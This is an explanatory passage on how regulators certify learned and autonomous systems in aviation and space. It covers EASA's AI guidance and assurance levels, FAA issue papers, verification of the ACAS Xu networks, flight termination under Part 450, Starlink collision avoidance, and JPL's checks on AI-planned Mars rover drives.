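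EASA accepts that all this may not fully open the "AI black box", and the Concept Paper has a separate part on mitigating the remaining risk. EASA also concedes that there are not yet accepted methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels of criticality. To help fill this gap, it managed a two-year research project called MLEAP, funded by the EU's Horizon Europe programme. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis looked for practical means of compliance on generalisation, data and robustness.

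For now, EASA will accept components trained on labelled examples only if they contain no level A or B items. For unsupervised learning, where the data have no labels, the limit is level D. The landing camera could qualify if a wrong position would be no worse than a major failure, which is plausible while the pilot can see the runway but much harder to argue in fog.

### How much authority does the system have?

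EASA also classifies systems by how they share decisions with people. At Level 1 the system supplies information or advice, and a person takes every action. At Level 2 it can choose and carry out actions, but the person oversees it and can override it. At Level 3 it has full authority, with a person safeguarding it remotely (3A) or no supervision (3B). In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) adds a Level 0 for automated processing of information that has no link to decisions.

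The landing camera would be Level 1 if it drew a guidance symbol for the pilot, Level 2 if the autopilot followed it under the pilot's supervision, and Level 3 on an aircraft with nobody able to intervene. These levels are separate from assurance levels A to E, which depend on the harm a failure could do. Even a system that only advises the pilot can be dangerous, for example if it displays a false altitude at night.

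EASA's conference paper warns that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". An applicant should show that the person can realistically do their task in abnormal conditions. A pilot watching the landing symbol 60 metres above the ground has only a few seconds to notice an error and abandon the approach. The applicant would need trials with pilots to show that this is enough time, including some in which the symbol is wrong after being right on many approaches.

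Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* outlines an ethics assessment that includes the risk of de-skilling. Pilots who follow the camera for years may become worse at judging an approach without it, which would weaken the safeguard that justified the system's low assurance level.

### When will the guidance become law?

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They turn the guidance into general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics in Level 1 and 2 systems, covering both supervised and unsupervised learning. They also address the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

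These general rules don't specify what each part of aviation must do. EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that the agency intends to amend, on subjects from aircraft design and drones to pilot licensing, air traffic control and aerodromes. A second proposal is meant to start that work. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and by 10 September EASA had published neither its responses nor the second proposal, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

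Meanwhile, the guidance has moved ahead of the rules. On 3 June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of the Concept Paper. EASA (2026) says the new issue covers Level 3 systems, including ones with no person present during the operation, and two more kinds of AI: symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicitly represented knowledge, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Comments closed on 12 August, and the issue was still a proposal in September.

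Reinforcement learning needs different evidence because there may be no set of labelled examples to audit. An agent that learns to land in a simulator generates its own training data through the actions it tries, so an assessor would have to examine the simulator and the reward. If the reward depends only on touchdown accuracy, the agent may learn to approach dangerously fast.

EASA can attach special conditions based on the Concept Paper to an individual project, so an applicant doesn't have to wait for the law. But an applicant who takes this route invests in meeting guidance that EASA may still change.

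### The joint standard is late

Regulators usually leave the technical detail to industry standards. American and European authorities both accept the software standard DO-178C, so a manufacturer can prepare one set of evidence for both. Since 2019 a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation electronics, has been drafting an equivalent for machine learning. SAE calls the draft ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324.

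The first issue of the standard will cover only supervised models that stop learning before release, and only aircraft functions at level C or below, according to the committee's presentation to an FAA meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). A company won't be able to use it for a level B function. It also leaves out information security and human factors, which other groups are studying.

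The draft also doesn't quite match EASA's limits. For air traffic software, which has its own scales, it extends to SWAL 2 and AL 3, levels at which EASA's second Concept Paper excludes learned components. A supplier could therefore follow the standard correctly and still have EASA reject its application.

After SAE's first ballot in April 2025, the committee had about 1,800 comments to address. It aimed to publish in June 2026 but missed that date. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's WG-114 still listed the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A report on reinforcement learning and a set of worked use cases are due by the end of June 2027.

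The two authorities also want different things from the standard. EASA is mainly worried about timing, because its rules need a standard to refer to. It also wants one text for aircraft and air traffic systems. The FAA objects that the draft puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the finished model.

### How does the FAA handle it?

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out principles and leaves detailed requirements for later. The FAA wants applicants to use existing certification methods unless these clearly don't work, and to start with simple, low-risk functions. It regards experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights as good places to gain experience. The roadmap also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because responsibility must stay with the people who design it.

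Where existing methods fail, the FAA and the applicant agree on a new one in a document called an issue paper. Collins Aerospace used this process for the network that recommends a cruising altitude. The network replaces a conventional calculation that needs a lot of computing power. Collins described the network, its ODD, its data and training, and its test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper setting out how such evidence could meet its requirements at level D. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the network had to meet the usual level of assurance even though it was only a small part of a larger system.

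Collins deliberately chose an easy case. The pilot can ignore a poor recommendation, and engineers can check the network's answer against the conventional calculation. A network that detects obstacles for an aircraft with no pilot would have neither safeguard.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has said it wants applicants to state how closely a finished model's outputs match the correct ones, what statistical error to expect in use, and how confident they are in each figure. It also wants them to show how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, whether the data cover the whole range of valid inputs, and how the model behaves outside its ODD. For the altitude network, the sensitivity requirement might limit how far the recommendation can move when the estimated wind changes by one knot.

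These questions overlap a great deal with EASA's. The main difference is that EASA is writing its framework before it approves many products, while the FAA hopes to learn from products before it writes one. The American approach lets individual applicants start sooner, but one company's issue paper gives the next company limited guidance, especially if the next company's function is more dangerous.

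The FAA still has no general route for those functions. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's library, covers research that ended in 2024. It describes great potential in autonomous flight control and collision avoidance, but also uncertainty about how to certify them confidently.

### ACAS Xu: turning a table into networks

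Collision avoidance is the best-studied example of what a proof about a network can achieve. Airliners carry TCAS II, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, but often raises unnecessary alerts. A newer family of systems, ACAS X, is meant to replace it. The version for drones, ACAS Xu, also gives turning instructions.

ACAS X begins with a lookup table, not a neural network. Its designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action can lead to several situations, each with a known probability. A computer calculates a score for every possible instruction in every situation and stores the scores in the table. In flight, the software looks up the current situation and picks the instruction with the best score.

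The table is too big for some flight computers. In the horizontal part of ACAS Xu, each situation is defined by the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its relative heading, both speeds, a time measure and the previous instruction. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the German Aerospace Center, puts the original table at hundreds of gigabytes. Even after designers thinned it by a factor of about 180, it exceeded 2 gigabytes, while the latest versions of one airliner flight computer have 512 megabytes of memory.

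Researchers therefore trained networks to reproduce the scores. The best-known version has 45 networks, one for each combination of nine time values and five previous instructions. Each takes the other five quantities as inputs and gives a score for each of five instructions: no action, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Between input and output are six layers of 50 ReLU units. The number of weights and offsets in one network is

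(5 × 50 + 50) + 5 × (50 × 50 + 50) + (50 × 5 + 5) = 13,305

All 45 together have about 600,000 numbers. At four bytes each, these take up 2.4 megabytes, nearly a thousandth of the reduced table.

### What did the proofs show?

A network that approximates the table may choose the wrong instruction, and a wrong turn could take the aircraft towards the intruder. Checking the network at every point in the table still leaves the positions between those points unchecked. In 2017 Katz and colleagues at Stanford University introduced Reluplex, a tool that can prove a statement about how the network behaves at all of those positions.

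One such statement was that if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. Reluplex treats the network as a set of equations and searches for an input that meets those conditions but produces different advice. Each ReLU unit can be off or on, and Reluplex considers the two cases separately only when it has to. If it shows that no such input exists, the statement holds for every input that meets the conditions, including those nobody tested.

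Reluplex found counterexamples to two of the ten properties and ran out of time on a third, although Christensen and colleagues describe this work as proving all ten. It also checked six of the ten on only one network each. The counterexamples were useful because they gave engineers exact inputs to investigate. The time limits are more worrying, because the computation required can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and these networks are tiny compared with one that interprets camera images.

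The proofs also cover only single moments in an encounter. The system gives a new instruction about every second, the pilot or autopilot takes time to respond, and the other aircraft may also turn. A network could give an acceptable instruction at each moment and still alternate between left and right until the aircraft collide. To prove that the aircraft stay apart, engineers have to model their motion, the delays and the sensor errors as well as the network.

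Later researchers have checked whole encounters for some systems. They start with a range of possible positions, calculate everywhere the two aircraft could be after the next instruction, and repeat. If none of these sets of positions includes a near collision, the whole encounter is safe within the model. According to Christensen and colleagues, researchers have proved such properties for HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical collision avoidance. But a comparison of several methods found none that was both complete and able to handle larger problems.

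### What changes if something checks the network in flight?

Engineers can find where the network is wrong and correct it there, instead of proving that it is always right. Christensen and colleagues do this with a "safety net". They compare the network with the table at every point and store the correct instruction wherever the two disagree. In flight, the software uses the stored instruction if there is one for the current situation, and otherwise runs the network.

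An earlier version of the idea used formal proofs. Its developers divided part of the problem into 304,000 boxes and checked whether the network agreed with the table throughout each one. It did in about 95 or 96 per cent of the boxes, and the developers added the rest to the list. They fixed both aircraft's speeds and considered only one value of the time measure.

The 2026 study covers all the time values for both HCAS and VCAS. Networks with three to five layers of about 50 to 100 units matched at least 97 per cent of the table. With the stored corrections included, the horizontal system shrank by almost three orders of magnitude and the vertical one by more than one. A less accurate network would need a longer list of corrections, which would use more memory but wouldn't make the system less faithful to the table.

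The company therefore only has to prove that the combination gives the same answer as the table. It doesn't have to explain the network or show that it generalises. This resembles conventional verification, with the table as an exact requirement.

The guarantee holds only at the grid points, but a real intruder is almost always between them. The system must either round its measurements to the grid or accept answers that the check didn't cover. HCAS also fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second, while the full ACAS X systems cover up to 10,000 times as many situations. And if the table gives bad advice in some encounter, the safety net will reproduce it.

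The list of corrections is a special kind of runtime monitor, a component that checks another one while it operates and takes over when necessary. Most monitors can't supply the right answer. For the landing camera, a conventional program might compare the network's position estimate with the one from satellite navigation and remove the guidance symbol if the two differ by more than 50 metres. Engineers could develop this short program to a high assurance level and argue that safety depends on it rather than on the network.

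That argument requires an independent source of information and a safe response when the sources disagree. The landing camera has both as long as the pilot can climb away and try again. But the monitor would miss an error of 40 metres, which is more than enough to put an aircraft beside the runway. A monitor for an obstacle detector would need another way to find obstacles, such as radar, and it would avoid the network's blind spots only if the radar detected what the camera missed.

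EASA currently allows no reduction in assurance level for items inside a machine-learning component. The wording seems to allow a conventional monitor outside the component. How much credit EASA gives that monitor could well determine whether a network can be part of a level A or B function, and an applicant would have to agree on the amount with EASA case by case.

### Which learned functions are flying?

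Airliners still do not appear to use learned components for safety-critical functions. The Collins altitude network has an agreed method of compliance, which sets out what evidence to supply, but this doesn't mean that an airline is using the network. The neural versions of ACAS Xu are research systems.

Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to grant its first formal approvals by the end of 2025. The agency's conference paper of September 2026 names no approved airborne product. It describes AI in aviation as "moving from research and experimentation into practical aviation applications" and predicts that near-term uses will be "incremental rather than dramatic".

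The systems EASA showed that month fit this prediction. Ryan reports that the agency chose ten finalists from 50 entries for a competition in Cologne. One finalist, made by Kairós Aeroespacial, helps cockpit crews organise information and compare options, and the company stresses that the pilot still makes the decisions. Another analyses safety reports, and a third helps engineers with certification paperwork.

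Learned software has more authority outside airliners. In 2022 and 2023, AI agents trained partly by reinforcement learning flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, with safety pilots on board who could take over. Small drones have used neural networks to avoid obstacles for years. Many of them need no design approval, because authorities limit the danger by restricting how much the drones weigh and where they fly. These flights provide experience with the technology, but not the kind of evidence needed to certify an airliner.

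### Does the bar keep out systems that would save lives?

Helicopters often fly near wires and trees, in dust, snow and darkness, where a pilot may see very little. Bezzecchi and colleagues list learned systems that could detect unforeseen obstacles, find casualties and recalculate a safe path. They argue that if the FAA and EASA don't agree on a common process, the cost of certifying everything twice would probably prevent companies from using machine learning at all.

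The complaint is also that judging a device by its own failures, without counting the accidents it prevents, can keep useful equipment out of aircraft. A wire detector that finds 95 per cent of wires would fall far short of a one-in-a-billion standard, yet it could prevent many crashes if the pilot now sees only half the wires.

Severity ranking partly resolves this. If the detector only adds warnings and the pilot flies as before, a missed wire leaves the pilot no worse off than having no detector, so the detector might qualify at a low assurance level. But a pilot who learns to trust it may start flying lower or in worse weather, which makes a missed wire much more dangerous. The applicant therefore has to show how pilots will use the system, but a few weeks of trials may not reveal habits that take years to form.

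EASA replies in its conference paper that AI "cannot lower safety expectations", but that the evidence should be in proportion to the risk and to how much people rely on the system. It also acknowledges that some AI applications offer safety improvements that conventional methods can't. This reply is strong for airliners, which are already so safe that a new system could worsen their record far more than improve it. It is weaker for rescue helicopters, because their flights are already much more dangerous and waiting for better evidence also leads to deaths. The FAA's plan to gain experience first on lower-risk flights will help rescue operators only if it eventually produces evidence they can use.

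## Who checks autonomous rockets, satellites and rovers?

The FAA also licenses commercial rocket launches in the United States, but under a very different standard from the one for airliners. A company may launch a rocket that will quite possibly explode, as long as the explosion is very unlikely to hurt anyone. The FAA's involvement mostly ends once a satellite is in orbit. The authorities that license satellites concentrate on radio use and debris and don't normally examine the software that steers them. Space agencies such as NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA) write software rules for their own missions and check their own compliance.

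Learned software has so far played only a small part in autonomous rockets, satellites and rovers. The onboard systems that destroy stray rockets follow fixed rules. The best-known use of learned software elsewhere in space is a pair of rover drives on Mars in December 2025. A general-purpose AI model planned the drives, and engineers checked them before sending the commands.

### How much danger may a launch cause?

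The American launch rules are known as Part 450. In March 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that it would handle all launch and re-entry licences under them, in place of four older sets of rules.

eCFR's *Safety Requirements*, the online text of the regulations, sets the limits in casualties, meaning deaths and serious injuries. A launch may cause no more than 0.0001 expected casualties among the general public, or one in 10,000 launches. No individual member of the public may face more than a one-in-a-million chance. Operators must also keep aircraft out of any area where the chance of dangerous debris hitting one exceeds one in a million.

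The collective limit adds up all the ways in which the rocket could fail. If each failure has probability p and would cause c casualties on average, the total is

E = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + p₃c₃ + …

Suppose a rocket has a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning towards a coastal town, where it would cause 0.5 casualties on average. This failure adds 0.00005 to the total, which is half the limit. A very rare accident that injures dozens of people could pass the same test. Part 450 therefore also limits the "conditional expected casualties", the average number of casualties if a particular failure happens. That number determines what kind of flight safety system the rocket needs. This equipment can end a flight before the rocket reaches people.

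| Average casualties if the failure happens | Flight safety system required |
|---|---|
| 0.001 or fewer | None for this purpose |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | One in which no credible fault increases the risk to the public |
| More than 0.01 | One with a design reliability of 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence |

The failure that threatens the town is 50 times above the highest threshold, so the rocket needs the most reliable kind of flight safety system. If that system fails once in 1,000 uses, and destroying the rocket over the sea hurts nobody, the expected casualties from this failure fall from 0.00005 to 0.00000005. An operator doesn't need a flight safety system if it can show that the rocket itself is reliable enough, but a new rocket has no flight record to use as evidence.

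### How does an onboard computer end a flight?

For decades, safety officers on the ground watched each rocket on tracking screens and sent a radio command to destroy it if it strayed. SpaceX's Falcon 9 first flew with an onboard system doing this job in February 2017. Before launch, engineers load the system with boundaries around protected areas and rules for when to act. During the flight, a computer uses satellite navigation and motion sensors to track the rocket's position and speed, and keeps recalculating where the rocket would land if its engines stopped at that moment.

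We can approximate this point by ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth. If a rocket at height h is climbing at speed u and moving sideways at speed v, it will fall for a time t and land a distance x away:

t = (u + √(u² + 2gh)) / g

x = vt

If a rocket's engines stopped at 30 km while it was climbing at 500 metres per second and moving sideways at 700, it would hit the ground about 144 seconds later and about 101 km away, ignoring air resistance. If that impact point crosses a boundary, the computer fires explosive charges that break the rocket up or, on some rockets, shuts down the engines.

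The computer has to act fast. If the engines push this rocket towards the coast at 20 metres per second squared, its predicted landing point moves nearly 3 km closer every second. A system that takes two seconds to act therefore needs a boundary at least 6 km further from the coast, plus room for the fragments to scatter. Part 450 requires operators to account for this delay when they draw the boundaries (450.108).

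The system must also end the flight if its tracking data become invalid and the rocket could still cross a boundary. A car's fallback is a safe stop, but the fallback for such a rocket is to destroy it while the debris will still land somewhere empty.

Engineers specify the boundaries and conditions in advance, so nothing in this process is learned. They can replay thousands of simulated flights to check that the computer makes the right decision each time. A neural network would add little, because the decision depends on a few measurements and a map.

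### What does a reliability of 0.999 mean?

By the 3/r rule, showing a reliability of 0.999 with 95 per cent confidence through testing alone would take about 3,000 successful activations in a row. No company would destroy 3,000 rockets to prove this, so Part 450 specifies the reliability of the design and lets operators combine analysis with tests of components (450.145).

Duplication helps a great deal. If either of two independent units can end the flight, each can fail as often as once in 32 attempts and both will still fail together less than once in 1,000 (1/32 × 1/32 = 1/1,024). Fewer than a hundred tests without a failure are enough to show that a unit is this reliable. But as in aircraft, duplication doesn't protect against errors in a program that both units run.

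For software, the FAA therefore relies on evidence about the development process, much as it does in aviation. Operators must identify any software or data that could endanger the public (450.141) and rank each item by how severe the danger is and how much control the item has over it. They must also show that each item's safety requirements are complete and correct, and nobody may approve their own work. A team independent of the developers must test any safety-critical item. The FAA's *Computing System Safety* (2021) gives guidance on doing this at each level of criticality.

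Part 450 might be easier to meet than DO-178C for a learned component, because it requires operators to trace safety requirements to test evidence but not to individual lines of code. Its reference to "data" would surely cover a network's weights. The safety requirements must also be complete, which would still be difficult to achieve for any component that works from camera images, for the reasons given earlier.

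An applicant can also propose another method, but under eCFR's *Launch and Reentry License Requirements* (2020), the applicant must show "clearly and convincingly" that the alternative is equally safe. This option covers the software rule but not the limits on individual risk or on collective risk, which is the number of people a launch is expected to hurt.

### Did the system work on Starship?

SpaceX's Starship, the largest rocket ever flown, made its first full test flight from Texas on 20 April 2023, under a Part 450 licence. Several engines failed, and the rocket lost altitude and began to tumble over the Gulf of Mexico. SpaceX reported that the onboard system sent the destruct command and that all the explosive charges fired as expected. But Elon Musk estimated that the rocket then took about 40 seconds to break up.

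The computer had made the right decision, and the charges had gone off. The mistake was assuming that these charges would quickly break up this rocket. No amount of software testing would have revealed that mistake, nor would counting successful detonations.

In the calculation above, 40 seconds of powered flight would have moved the predicted landing point more than 100 km. Starship was tumbling rather than accelerating steadily, so it strayed much less than that, and the debris from the break-up fell in the sea. Nobody was hurt, largely because people had been kept out of the danger area, a precaution that didn't depend on the flight safety system.

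Part 450 does require operators to learn from such failures. They must compare flight data with their earlier assumptions and resolve any inconsistency before the next flight (450.103). Their risk calculations must also be at least as cautious as the evidence from past mishaps suggests (450.101). SpaceX strengthened and requalified the system, and the FAA closed the investigation in September 2023, listing 63 corrective actions. On the second flight, that November, the onboard system destroyed the upper stage after detecting that the stage had broken one of the system's rules.

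This approach combines approval in advance with learning from failures. It works because a test launch can fail without killing anyone. The FAA can close the sea and airspace under the flight path for a few hours, but nobody can clear the streets of San Francisco each time a company updates its driverless taxis.

### Is the FAA loosening the rules?

The US government wants faster licensing. An executive order of August 2025 directed the Department of Transportation to reconsider Part 450, and in November 2026 the FAA proposed three changes, with comments due by 9 December.

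One change proposed by the FAA would let operators decide, phase by phase, whether they need to be able to abort the flight. At present, they can stop relying on an abort only if the conditions for doing so hold for the rest of the flight. According to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026), the FAA expects some operators to want to switch the abort capability off for one phase and on again for a later one. This may be sensible over an empty ocean, where an abort would protect nobody. But the software would then have to detect when the next phase begins, and an error could leave the capability off when the rocket approaches land.

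A second proposal would let operators of vehicles that fall out of orbit without control show that the vehicle would break into pieces too small or scattered to injure several people in one event, instead of calculating conditional casualties. Jspace News reports that the FAA expects this to save each applicant about 60 hours of engineering work. A third proposal would replace a confusing calculation with a single average.

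In October the FAA had proposed more flexibility in showing that an alternative is equally safe, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Five Actions to Accelerate Commercial*. None of these changes would raise the limit of one expected casualty in 10,000 launches. But the government plans a larger overhaul in 2027, according to the department's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space*. That overhaul may change or remove the software rule, § 450.141. The Aerospace Rulemaking Committee, which advised the FAA on Part 450, worded one recommendation to apply "should FAA keep § 450.141".

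### Who supervises a satellite?

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space and requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of those companies. It doesn't specify what a government has to check.

In the United States, the FAA's licence covers the launch. For a rocket that delivers satellites, the launch ends at around the time the rocket has released them and its own parts are safe. The FAA also reviews the payload before launch, except for anything that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) or the Department of Commerce regulates. A satellite needs radio frequencies, so in practice the FCC's radio licence is the main approval for a commercial communications satellite.

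The FCC added rules on space debris in 2004 and rewrote them in 2020 (Federal Register, 2020). The 2020 rules required applicants to show that each satellite had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a large object during its time in orbit. They also limited the danger from pieces that reach the ground. In 2022 the FCC added a rule requiring satellites in low orbit to come down within five years of finishing their missions.

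The 2020 rules let applicants count a manoeuvrable satellite's collision risk as zero whenever it would be avoiding large objects effectively. The calculation therefore assumed that the collision-avoidance software worked, which a company in aviation would have to prove.

The FCC is moving towards lighter review. In July 2026 it adopted new licensing rules called Part 100, and the FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026) calls this approach "default to yes". Applicants certify that their systems comply with the rules, and the FCC presumes that a compliant system is in the public interest. Its staff concentrate on exceptions such as waiver requests. This process resembles self-certification of cars, except that the company still needs a licence. Most licences will last 20 years by default. An operator could replace its navigation software many times in that period, so the government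 will need other ways to provide the continuing supervision that the treaty requires.

The same reform includes one such way. The FCC (2026) says operators will have to share data on where their satellites are. This will help others avoid them and notice when one behaves strangely. The FCC has also asked for further comments on debris.

A recent decision shows how narrow the FCC's review can be. Reflect Orbital applied to fly a satellite that reflects sunlight towards Earth, and objectors raised concerns about astronomy, wildlife and aviation safety. The FCC granted a two-year licence and declined to settle most of these concerns because they were unrelated to radio or debris. In *FAA and FCC Actions Signal Narrower Reviews for Commercial Space Activities* (2026), Morgan Lewis asks whether approval of one part of a mission amounts to a review of the whole, and such approval clearly does not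 amount to a review of the steering software.

The FAA has not filled the gap either. In January 2026 it stopped work on a proposal to make companies remove spent rocket parts from orbit within 25 years, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Pulls Plug on Rocket Trash Rule* (2026).

The European Commission proposed a broader law, the EU Space Act, in June 2025. It would apply from 2030, including to foreign companies that offer space services in the EU, and would set common requirements for debris, collision avoidance, cybersecurity and environmental impact. European authorities would then have more to check than the FCC does, but the proposal doesn't cover how developers train a model.

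### How do Starlink satellites avoid collisions?

SpaceX's Starlink internet network is by far the largest group of satellites, with more than 9,000 working by the end of 2025. People couldn't plan every collision-avoidance manoeuvre at that scale, so the satellites do much of the planning automatically.

The US military and private companies track objects in orbit and predict close approaches. SpaceX combines these predictions with its satellites' own positions. If the chance of a collision is above a threshold, software on the satellite plans a small change of orbit, which the thrusters carry out. SpaceX shares its satellites' predicted paths so that other operators can check them against their own.

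The chance of a collision depends on how close the objects should come and how well we know where they are. If R is their combined radius, d the predicted distance between them and σ the uncertainty in that distance, assumed equal in both directions, then for small objects

P ≈ (R² / 2σ²) × e^(−d² / 2σ²)

Suppose R is 10 metres, d is 300 metres and σ is 100 metres. Then P is about 1 in 18,000. Many operators move a satellite only when the risk exceeds 1 in 10,000, so they would leave it where it is. SpaceX started with a threshold of 1 in 100,000 and had lowered it to about 3 in 10 million by the end of 2025, so a Starlink satellite would move. If better tracking halved σ to 50 metres, P would fall to about 1 in 3 billion and no operator would need to move its satellite.

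Bad tracking can also make a dangerous approach look safe. Even if two objects are heading straight for each other, a tracking uncertainty of 10 km gives a collision probability of only 1 in 2 million. SpaceX's low threshold would still trigger a manoeuvre, but the usual threshold would not.

A low threshold also matters because small risks add up. If satellites did not manoeuvre to avoid 300,000 approaches a year, each with a risk just under 1 in 10,000, we would expect as many as 30 collisions. If each risk were 3 in 10 million, we would expect about 0.1. SpaceX told the FCC that Starlink satellites made nearly 300,000 avoidance manoeuvres in the year to November 2025, or about three a month for each satellite. This count is a poor measure of danger on its own, because it rose steeply partly as a result of SpaceX lowering the threshold and partly because it launched more satellites.

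SpaceX calls the software autonomous, but it may not be learned. SpaceX's public descriptions mention orbit predictions, probabilities and a threshold, all of which engineers can program by hand. SpaceX hasn't published the code, so outsiders can't rule out a learned part.

### What can other operators check?

Automatic avoidance works only if operators know what the other satellite will do. In September 2019 ESA had to move its Aeolus weather satellite out of the way of a Starlink satellite. ESA and SpaceX had earlier agreed that no manoeuvre was necessary. The estimated collision risk then rose to more than 1 in 1,000, but a fault in SpaceX's paging system kept its staff from seeing the later messages.

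Two satellites that both move to avoid a collision can end up in each other's way. NASA and SpaceX agreed in 2021 that Starlink satellites would move and NASA's spacecraft would stay on course. This rule is much like the crossing rule for ships, but it binds only NASA and SpaceX.

China had no such agreement. In December 2021 it told the United Nations that its space station had twice moved to avoid Starlink satellites that year, and complained that it couldn't predict how one of the satellites would manoeuvre. The United States replied that neither close approach had met its threshold for a warning. Both governments might have been right, since the danger depends on how much each side knows about the other's plans.

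SpaceX has had the same problem from the other side. In December 2025 a newly launched Chinese satellite passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite, and SpaceX complained that the launch operator hadn't coordinated with it. Even good avoidance software can't plan around a satellite whose path nobody has shared.

Outside trackers can see when a satellite changes orbit and compare its actual path with the one SpaceX predicted. They can't see how the software chose among possible manoeuvres or how often it failed to make one it should have made. The manoeuvre counts come from SpaceX. A regulator could get much better evidence without reading any code by requiring operators to report missed manoeuvres, manoeuvres that increased the risk, and satellites that can no longer steer.

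### Don't operators bear their own losses?

The usual argument for not regulating satellite software is that operators already have a reason to be careful, because they lose the satellite if it crashes. SpaceX has an especially strong reason, because debris from a Starlink satellite would mostly threaten other Starlink satellites nearby. Most Starlink satellites also fly low enough for drag from the thin upper atmosphere to bring debris down within a few years.

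But a collision also harms people who had no say in it. Objects in low orbit often meet at about 10 km per second, and at that speed a one-kilogram fragment carries as much energy as 12 kilograms of TNT. In February 2009 a dead Russian satellite hit a working American one, Iridium 33, nearly 800 km up. The crash produced around 2,000 pieces large enough to track. Other operators have been steering their satellites around them ever since, and many of the pieces will stay in orbit for decades.

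The law does little to make the responsible party pay. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a government must pay for any damage its space objects cause on the ground. The Soviet Union paid Canada 3 million Canadian dollars after a nuclear-powered satellite came down there in 1978. But for damage in orbit, the victim must prove fault, which is hard without agreed traffic rules and would be harder if the cause lay in software that nobody outside the company had seen. In 2020, the FCC asked for views on indemnification, a promise by operators to cover such costs.

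The argument from self-interest is therefore fairly good for Starlink but weak for a small company with one satellite in a high, crowded orbit. It will also weaken as the number of satellites grows. Aviation Week's *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers* reports that the FCC has authorised SpaceX to launch up to 1 million satellites. A hundredfold increase in satellites creates about 10,000 times as many pairs that could collide, although careful spacing keeps most of these pairs apart.

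The argument holds best for software that can't move the satellite. In 2020 ESA launched PhiSat-1, a small satellite that used a neural network to discard cloudy pictures before sending the rest to Earth, so a mistake by the network meant losing a picture.

### How do space agencies check their own software?

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization, in which ESA, national agencies and industry write common standards, published a handbook, ECSS-E-HB-40-02A, in November 2024. It advises engineers on how to develop, verify and validate machine-learning functions for space. Projects do not have to follow this guidance, but an agency can write specific requirements into its contract with the manufacturer.

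NASA's projects must follow its general software rules, which the agency adjusts to the mission. Software for spacecraft that carry people falls into the strictest class, and software for robotic missions falls into the next. NASA also has a group that independently checks software for its most important missions.

NASA's software rules assume hand-written code. For safety-critical software, NASA requires tests to cover every condition in every decision, as aviation regulators do at level A. It also limits how many branches a piece of code may contain. A neural network could easily meet both requirements without working well, just as it could pass aviation's coverage tests. NASA would need other evidence before it put a network in control of something dangerous.

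### How did engineers check the AI-planned drives on Mars?

In December 2025 NASA used a learned model to help drive its Perseverance rover, but kept the model on Earth. A radio signal took about 20 minutes to reach Mars at the time, so nobody could steer the rover directly. Human planners normally study the terrain and mark waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. The rover then drives between them, using its navigation software, AutoNav, to avoid obstacles.

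For two drives, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the rover for NASA, gave this planning to Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes how the model used pictures from orbit and slope data to identify hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, and produced a continuous route. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

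The engineers had given the model data and experience from years of driving the rover. The model built the route from ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its own draft, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. It also wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

JPL then ran the commands through a "digital twin", a simulated copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. The simulation confirmed that the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software, and predicted where the rover would go and what hazards it might meet. Engineers also reviewed the route and made small changes. In one narrow corridor, images from the ground showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly than images from orbit did, so the drivers plotted that part more precisely.

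JPL describes the route as planned "without the input of human route planners" and says the model used the same imagery and data as those planners do. Anthropic's account adds that the drivers made a change and that the model hadn't seen the ground-level pictures, which better explains why the process was safe. A simulation can only include terrain that its map shows, so people with a different source of information could catch something the simulation might have missed.

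JPL needed to know only that these particular routes were safe, not that the model was reliable in general. An experienced rover driver can check a route by reading it, and the engineers had time to do so before the rover moved. AutoNav could still steer around a rock that everyone had overlooked. There is no time for such a check when a system must react to a passing car or aircraft.

Two successful drives are also very weak evidence of how often the model would plan a bad one. If half its routes were dangerous, it would still have a one in four chance of planning two safe ones in a row. The engineers' review is better evidence, because they looked at each route in detail and found little to correct.

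The worst outcome could have been the loss of a NASA rover. That is still a serious risk. In 2009 the Spirit rover got stuck in sand and never drove again. Anthropic reports that the engineers expect the model to halve the time they spend on planning. Saving time on drawing the route carries little risk, but if a long run of good routes leads people to spend less time checking them as well, they may miss a hazard like the sand that trapped Spirit.

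## What would one obstacle detector have to prove in each domain?

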